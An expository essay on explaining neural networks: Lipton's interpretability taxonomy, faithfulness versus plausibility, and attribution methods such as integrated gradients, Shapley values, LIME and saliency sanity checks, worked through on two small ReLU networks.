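# Explaining deep neural networks: attribution, simulability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

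## Four things that explaining a neural network can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Deep networks, which have many layers, sort medical images, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone who has built a network and can print out every number in it may therefore be unable to explain any of its outputs.

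Research on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI. People who ask for an explanation can want different things. A person whose loan application failed probably wants to know which entries on the form counted against them. They need *attribution*, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. An operator who relies on the model might want to follow its calculation, or at least predict its output, in reasonable time. *Simulability* is the degree to which a person can do this. An engineer may want *decomposability*, which means that every input, parameter and intermediate calculation has an understandable meaning. Someone about to retrain the model on new data may care most about *algorithmic transparency*, which means understanding whether the training procedure converges, what it converges to, and whether it will work on data nobody has tried yet.

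### How a network computes and learns

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and bias 1, the input (3, 1) gives the sum 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. The input (0, 2) gives 0 − 4 + 1 = −3, so it outputs 0.

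Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and the numbers their neurons produce on a given input are called activations. Without the ReLU, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The ReLU divides the space of inputs into regions. Inside each region the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant, with different weights in different regions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) restates the theorem that makes this precise.

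The *gradient* of an output with respect to the inputs is a list of slopes, one for each input, that measure how fast the output changes when that input changes a little. For the neuron above, the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −2), the same as the weights. At (0, 2) it is (0, 0), because the sum is well below zero and a small change in the inputs leaves the output at 0.

Training also uses a gradient, but with respect to the weights. A *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and the computer repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w, outputs w times x, starts at w = 1, and should output 6 when x = 2. It outputs 2, so the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size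 of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. In a large network, the computer adjusts billions of weights at once, using the chain rule of calculus to work out the slopes layer by layer, backwards from the output.

The loss, plotted over all possible settings of the weights, forms an *error surface*, and training moves downhill on it. For a linear model, which is a single weighted sum with no hidden layers, the surface under squared error is a single bowl. A deep network's surface is more complicated, and the low point that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

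Most language models today use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. The model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. That list, the *residual stream*, runs through the whole network. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each component as reading from the stream, performing a computation and adding its result back in. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, are small networks of the kind just described that work on one token's position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that the word "neuron" is ambiguous, since it can refer to a single dimension of any activation. That paper uses it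 only for the numbers in the middle layer of an MLP, before the MLP writes back to the stream, and "MLP neuron" means the same below.

### Lipton's scheme

Three of the four goals come from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose classification also has a place for attribution. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and argued that it covered several distinct ideas. Lipton grouped these ideas under transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, whether or not the explanation reveals how the model works.

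A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts or in its training. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model "simulatability", which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited, so estimates of a reasonable time probably differ by only several orders of magnitude. Simulatability may also have two versions, one concerning the size of the whole model and the other the length of the calculation for a single prediction. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too big to take in, but each path from the first question to a verdict can still be short.

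Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A node in a decision tree might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Lipton warns against accepting such explanations too readily. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity, so the weight doesn't reflect vaccination alone.

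Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning algorithm. For linear models, people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets they have not seen. This gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself on new data. When Lipton wrote, deep learning's training procedures were clearly powerful, but nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

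Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualisations, appeals to similar cases (this tumour resembles those malignant ones) and local explanations, which describe the model's behaviour near one input. Lipton lists saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which an output is most sensitive, among the local explanations, so attribution is post-hoc. This classification seems right, because a biologist with a full set of attribution scores knows which stretches of DNA mattered to a prediction but still cannot redo the calculation. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) makes simulatability and decomposability design requirements for a model, and rejects attribution as a substitute because it does not supply the rules or steps behind a prediction.

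Lipton allows some overlap between transparency and post-hoc explanation, since some post-hoc analyses try to uncover the significance of individual parameters, which is a question about transparency. Nor is post-hoc explanation inferior to transparency. Humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, so if they are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain their decisions afterwards, and they may do so through a different process from the one that produced the decisions.

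### Are linear models easier to understand?

Lipton used this scheme to test the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The belief holds for algorithmic transparency, for the reasons already given, but it holds less well for simulability. A linear model with 100,000 inputs takes 100,000 multiplications, too many to do by hand, while a compact network may take a dozen.

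Lipton argues that deep networks can even be more decomposable than linear models. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs whose meaning is clear, such as pixels or blood-pressure readings. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to reach similar accuracy, and its weights then apply to quantities that are hard to describe. Deep networks also learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or put into words, which gives them an advantage in some kinds of post-hoc explanation.

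The part about decomposability seems the weakest. Lipton's definition requires meaningful parameters and calculations as well as meaningful inputs, and a network that reads pixels has so far met only the requirement on inputs. The argument still supports the more modest point that neither kind of model is more interpretable in every sense. Lipton concludes that any claim of interpretability should specify a definition. Someone who claims a form of transparency can show it directly, but someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

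### How the terms drifted

Later surveys adopted Lipton's vocabulary but loosened the definitions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept all three names for transparency and gave attribution its own post-hoc heading, "feature relevance". But they describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, and illustrate it with the error surface of a linear model, which concerns training. They also nest the three properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton makes no such claim, and it is hard to see why it should be true. A person can step through a network of five weights whose inputs are anonymous codes without learning what the codes mean or whether training would find those weights again.

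Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, moved further from training. Their example of an algorithmically transparent model is k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases, because its procedure for producing an output is clear. They return to training, however, when they explain why neural networks fail the test, citing the loss function. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) also applies the term to the path from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) completes the shift away from training. It cites Lipton but defines algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. It counts k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, as examples, and places linear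 regression, the kind of model Lipton used to illustrate the term, under decomposability.

If the newer sense requires only that the path from input to output be open to inspection, every deep network with downloadable weights is algorithmically transparent, since anyone who has the weights can inspect every multiplication. If a person must also be able to follow the path, the term means roughly what simulability means. In both cases, there is no longer a term for understanding training.

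Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, still use "algorithmic transparency" to refer to the learning algorithm. They mistakenly reported "explainability" as Lipton's umbrella term, but later added a footnote explaining that Lipton's term is "interpretability".

The meanings of the other two terms have also shifted. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations, which makes it a test of the explanations more than of the model. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls a model decomposable if its output can be split into contributions from individual inputs and interactions between them, which is close to attribution.

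From here on, algorithmic transparency always concerns training, and decomposability has Lipton's meaning. Simulability covers both working through a calculation and predicting its result, and a person may be able to do one without the other.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be of the right kind and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Researchers often conflate the two. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will probably produce plausible explanations of another model's decisions, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes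 the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

Lipton had a similar worry about explanations optimized to please people. In the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added that work on verbal and visual explanations lacked a rigorous standard of correctness, and that researchers sometimes avoided the issue by asking people which explanations they preferred.

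Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who could would not have needed the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though no highlighted word had anything to do with the model's decision.

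Existing tests of faithfulness rest, on their analysis, on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Real models rarely satisfy these conditions in full, so a critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that no method will be strictly faithful. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task or for a given range of inputs.

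The field still has no agreed measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The problem is more pressing for language models because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train these models in ways that favour plausibility.

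### Two small networks

In a large network it is hard to check which goal an explanation has met. Two networks small enough to work through by hand make this easier. Each takes two inputs, x1 and x2:

A = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network A has one hidden neuron, with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1. Its output layer multiplies that neuron's activation by −1 and adds 1. Network B has two hidden neurons, each with weights 1 and 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. Its output layer subtracts the second activation from the first. At the input (1, 1), setting either input alone to 0 does not change A's output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a similar example to criticise earlier attribution methods in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

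Both networks depend only on the sum of the inputs, s = x1 + x2. Substituting t = 1 − s into the identity 1 − ReLU(t) = min(1, 1 − t) gives A = min(1, s). *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses the same identity to show that networks with different structures can compute the same function. When s is below 0, both neurons in B output 0, so B = 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, so B = s. When s is above 1, both are active, so B = s − (s − 1) = 1.

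| Sum of the inputs, s | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | s | 0 |
| from 0 to 1 | s | s |
| above 1 | 1 | 1 |

So A and B agree when x1 + x2 is at least 0 and disagree everywhere else. For example, at (−1, 0), A gives 1 − ReLU(2) = −1, while B gives ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−2) = 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. A and B are not functionally equivalent, but someone who tried only non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightness, would see no difference in their outputs. The two networks also cast doubt on the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because they make identical predictions on those inputs even though one uses a single hidden neuron and the other uses two.

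Attribution means determining how much of the output 1 at the input (1, 1) is due to x1 and how much to x2. Simulability means that a person who has studied one of the networks, or read an explanation of it, can predict its output on a new input such as (−1, 0). Decomposability means being able to say what, if anything, each hidden neuron stands for. Algorithmic transparency means being able to say which function training would arrive at if x1 + x2 were at least 0 in every training example, in which case A and B would fit the data equally well.

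## Attribution: how credit is divided among the inputs

An attribution divides the credit for one output, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", by giving each input feature a score. Features that lowered the output get negative scores. Most methods compare the output with the model's output for a *baseline*, a reference input such as a black image. If f is the model, x the input and b the baseline, the amount to divide among the features is f(x) − f(b).

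Network A outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − 3) = 1 at the input (2, 1) and 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The difference to explain is therefore 1, and the standard methods divide it in several ways.

### Gradients and occlusion

The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their *saliency map* shows, for each pixel, the largest gradient magnitude among the colour channels. Computing the map for a given image and class takes a single backward pass through the network.

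At (2, 1), the hidden neuron in A receives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and outputs 0. It would still output 0 after a small change to either input, so the gradient is (0, 0). This gradient is correct for small changes, but it gives the inputs no credit for together raising A's output from 0 to 1, a problem called saturation.

Occlusion instead makes a large change to the input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". A patch's score is f(x) minus the output when a neutral value replaces the patch, which requires one run of the network per patch. The user chooses the neutral value and the patch size.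 *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and describes 35 × 35 as a good trade-off between sharp and smooth maps.

In network A, setting x1 to 0 gives the input (0, 1), and setting x2 to 0 gives (2, 0). The output is still 1 in both cases, so both scores are 0, because either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum. Setting both to 0 at once would reveal the effect, but a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs to try, and the redundancy may involve more than two features.

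### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, gets round saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the scores must add up to f(x) − f(b).

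For network A, the points on the line are (2α, α), so the inputs add up to 3α. Until α reaches 1/3, this sum is below 1, so the output equals the sum and both slopes are 1. After that, the output is constant and both slopes are 0. Each integral is therefore 1/3, and the scores are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for x1 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for x2.

In practice the computer averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. With 10 points on A, at α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, three gradients are 1 and seven are 0. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.3, and their total is 0.1 too low, a sign that 10 points are too few. With 100 points the scores are 0.66 and 0.33. In the paper's own applications, 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5%. Each point requires one gradient calculation.

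The scores depend heavily on the baseline, even for the same network and input. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), A already outputs 1 there, so there is no difference in output to explain. Every gradient along the line is 0, and so are both scores. The paper recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the picture has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and can never receive credit, no matter how much the network relies on it. In tabular data the meaning of zero may be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. An average baseline avoids relying on an arbitrary zero, but a person of average height then always gets a score of 0 for height.

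The path is also a choice. All smooth paths between the same two points give the same total credit, but they may divide it differently among the inputs. For example, if x1 rises to 2 before x2 changes, x1 gets the whole credit of 1.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a game. Applied to a model, the players are the features. They arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

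φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering.

If an absent feature takes its baseline value, network A has v = 0 with no features present and v = 1 with x1, x2 or both present. Whichever feature is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders.

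Exact calculation requires computing v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features, so software usually samples orders or sets at random.

A harder problem is what v(S) should mean, since a network cannot run with an input missing and something has to fill the gap. There are three common answers:

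- *A single baseline.* The absent features take the values of one reference input, as in the calculation above.
- *Random draws.* The absent features take values from other examples in the data, whatever the present features are. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the result equals the average of the single-baseline scores over those examples.
- *Conditional draws.* The absent features take values that are likely given the present ones. If a patient is tall, the replacement weight comes from tall people.

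*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which follows the causal structure of the data.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue for conditional draws, because no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Random draws and fixed baselines can also create impossible inputs, such as a very tall person with the weight of a toddler, and a network's output for such inputs may mean little. But conditional draws require the distribution of some features given others. That distribution is usually unknown and, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, has to be approximated.

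Conditional Shapley values can also give credit to features that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the trained model used only three of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while single-baseline values gave them 0. An extreme case shows why this can happen. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, regardless of how the model uses it.

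So the right choice depends on the purpose. Conditional draws can give credit to inputs the network didn't use, which makes them unsuitable for finding out which inputs it used. They may be reasonable for finding out which facts about a person predict the network's output. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for fixed traits, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

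### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without looking inside. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the input by removing random sets of parts.
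3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Fit a weighted sum g to the outputs, counting variants more heavily the closer they are to the original.

The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where z is a variant and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls with its distance D from the original. The weights in g are the attribution. The user chooses the parts, the replacement for a removed part, the distance measure, the width σ and the maximum number of parts with non-zero weights. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for the Inception image network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no set of patches explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

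Network A has four variants. Three of them have output 1, and the one with both inputs removed has output 0. Suppose the original has weight 1 in the fit, and each removal multiplies the weight by a number a between 0 and 1. The best-fitting sum then gives each input a score of a/(1 + a). If all variants count equally (a = 1), both scores are 1/2. If a = 0.1, both are about 0.09, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they approach 0, matching the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warned that LIME's local region might not extend beyond the flat part of the function. With larger inputs, the random choice of variants also adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

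Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the weights are right. They called their approach SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations, and this version of it Kernel SHAP. A variant that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces g to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the full input. For A, this means that the constant term is 0 and that the two scores add up to 1. The two variants with one input left each have weight 1/2 and output 1, so the best compromise is 1/2 and 1/2, the same as before.

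Other versions of SHAP are faster but work only on particular kinds of model. Tree SHAP is exact for decision trees. Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network one component at a time, and Sundararajan and Najmi object that its scores then depend on how the network arranges the calculation. For the product x1 × x2 × x3, with all inputs 1 and all baselines 0, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. The Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each.

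### What the axioms rule out

There is no list of correct scores to check these methods against, so their inventors often defend them with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). | The gradient and occlusion, whose scores for A add up to 0 instead of 1. |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. | The gradient. At (2, 0), x1 alone has raised A's output to 1, but the slope is 0. |
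| Implementation invariance | Networks that give equal outputs on all inputs get the same scores. | Deep SHAP, as in the product example. |
| Dummy | A feature that the function ignores scores 0. | Conditional Shapley values. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. | Saliency maps that drop the sign of the gradient, since opposite slopes should cancel. |
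| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values and equal baselines, score the same. | A single fixed order of arrival, which at (1, 1) would give x1 all the credit for A's output. |

Completeness is called "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in SHAP. It lets a user read a score of 0.3 as a contribution of 0.3 to the output. It does not determine how a method splits the total among the features, so the scores can add up exactly and still credit the wrong ones.

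Two older methods, DeepLIFT (from Shrikumar and colleagues) and layer-wise relevance propagation, also violate implementation invariance. Both pass scores backwards through the network using special rules in place of slopes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* presents two networks that compute the same function, and shows that each method scores one network differently from the other at the input (3, 1). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts this result.

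Supporters of both integrated gradients and Shapley values claim that the axioms single out their method. For integrated gradients, this holds only among methods based on a single path, where it is the only one that always respects symmetry. Single-baseline Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy every axiom in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi identify two properties that separate the methods. *Proportionality* requires that if the function depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. Network A is such a function, which is why integrated gradients splits the credit 2 to 1. *Demand monotonicity* requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, dummy, symmetry, indifference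 to units of measurement and some technical conditions. Replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity leaves only single-baseline Shapley values.

I see no general reason to prefer one of these properties to the other.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* similarly calls a preference between integrated gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective for the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each input.

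In their uniqueness theorem for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, *missingness* (absent features score 0) and *consistency* (a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present). Sundararajan and Najmi point out that crediting features in a fixed order of arrival also satisfies all three. Adding symmetry, as Shapley did, makes the theorem correct. But the theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't determine whether to use a baseline, random draws or conditional draws.

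### Different questions, and the same scores for network B

All of the scores for A are correct answers, but to different questions.

| Method | Question | Main choices | Cost | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if one input changes slightly? | Whether to keep the sign | One backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | How much does the output fall if one input goes to its baseline? | Replacement value, patch size | One run per patch | 0, 0 |
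| Integrated gradients | How much of the change comes through each input as all of them move together from the baseline? | Baseline, path, number of points | One gradient per point | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley values | How much does an input add on average, if inputs arrive in random order? | Meaning of removal, sampling | Up to 2ᵈ runs | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LIME | Which weighted sum best fits the outputs around this input? | Parts, replacement, neighbourhood | Often thousands of runs | a/(1 + a) each |

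Network B, which is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), gets the same scores. At (2, 1) both of its hidden neurons are active and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is (0, 0). Its outputs at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) are all 1, and its output at (0, 0) is 0. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME use only these four outputs, so they give the same results as for A. Along the line from the baseline, only the first neuron is active until α = 1/3, and the slope with respect to each input is 1. After that, the two neurons' slopes cancel. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2/3 and 1/3 again.

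The scores don't show that A uses one hidden neuron and B uses two. A baseline with a negative sum would give the networks different scores, but only because their functions differ there. If two networks had equal outputs for every input, implementation invariance would require their scores to match, however different their mechanisms.

### Ordering the family

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores backwards through the layers. Shapley methods depend mainly on the value function, integrated gradients on the baseline and path, LIME and occlusion on the altered inputs, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on the backward rule. Their main conclusion is that every attribution method makes assumptions. When two methods disagree about a prediction,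 the disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

Covert and colleagues had earlier classified 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Under this scheme, occlusion and single-baseline Shapley values can use the same replacement values and the same output, and differ only in the summary. Occlusion removes each feature once from the full input, while Shapley values average the effect of removing it over every set of other features. In Network A, this difference alone changes the scores from 0 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2.

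### Tokens and internal parts

For a language model, the natural features are the tokens of the prompt, and the number to explain is the score or probability of a particular next token. A reply of 100 tokens therefore needs 100 separate attributions, unless the user combines the tokens' probabilities into a single number.

A model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the slope for one of those numbers means little to a person. Integrated gradients can score every number in the list, and because the scores are additive, they can be summed to score the token. The usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros. This corresponds to no real word, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the method linked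 "how many" to numerical answers, as expected, but also found that the name "charles" pushed the model towards the yes/no type. In a translation system, it traced the German "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". This network was more non-linear, and each attribution needed 100 to 1,000 points along the path.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley-value methods can delete or replace tokens, but the resulting sentences may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for most prompts, since even 30 tokens have more than a billion subsets. Grouping tokens into phrases or sentences reduces the computation but gives a coarser attribution.

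A transformer's attention weights set how much information comes from each earlier token, so they can be read as an attribution. This attribution is incomplete because information also reaches the output by other routes, such as the MLPs. Critics of this reading, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, also found that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

The same mathematics can assign credit to parts inside a network. *Conductance* uses the same straight-line path as integrated gradients but measures how much of the change in output passes through each hidden neuron. The scores for a layer again add up to f(x) − f(b). In network A, the hidden neuron falls from 1 to 0 between the baseline and (2, 1), and the output layer multiplies it by −1, so its conductance is 1. In B, the first neuron rises from 0 to 3 and has a conductance of 3, while the second rises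 from 0 to 2 and has a conductance of −2. These scores do distinguish the two networks, but they do not identify what any neuron represents. Attribution graphs for language models extend the idea to chains of internal features.

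## What an attribution does and does not establish

An attribution method always returns scores, whether or not they reflect anything the network has learned. A saliency map may highlight the bird in a photograph only because the bird has sharp edges, in which case the map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing about birds. Early users often judged saliency maps by eye, and such a map would have looked right to them.

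### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change in both tests.

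The experiments used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Besides the gradient and integrated gradients, the methods included Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Grad-CAM uses a late layer that keeps a coarse layout of the image, and highlights the areas whose activations raise the class score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

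When layers of the network were randomized, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with completely random ones. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

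Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores changed little. But when the ranking included the scores' signs, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Each score is a pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by an average gradient, so the image's outline remains visible even when the gradient is random.

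Network A behaves the same way. If randomisation changes its output weight from −1 to 0.5, the integrated gradients at (2, 1) change from 2/3 and 1/3 to −1/3 and −1/6. The signs reverse, but x1's attribution is still twice x2's, so a map showing only relative sizes would look the same.

Passing these checks is weak evidence in a method's favour. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise get excellent results, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

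A correct map may also rightly stay the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it. At (2, 1) the hidden neuron in A is off, so the gradient is (0, 0) whatever the output weight. The gradient would fail the check at that input despite being correct. When Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of photographs with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation was clearly better than both the gradient and integrated gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the output.

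The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

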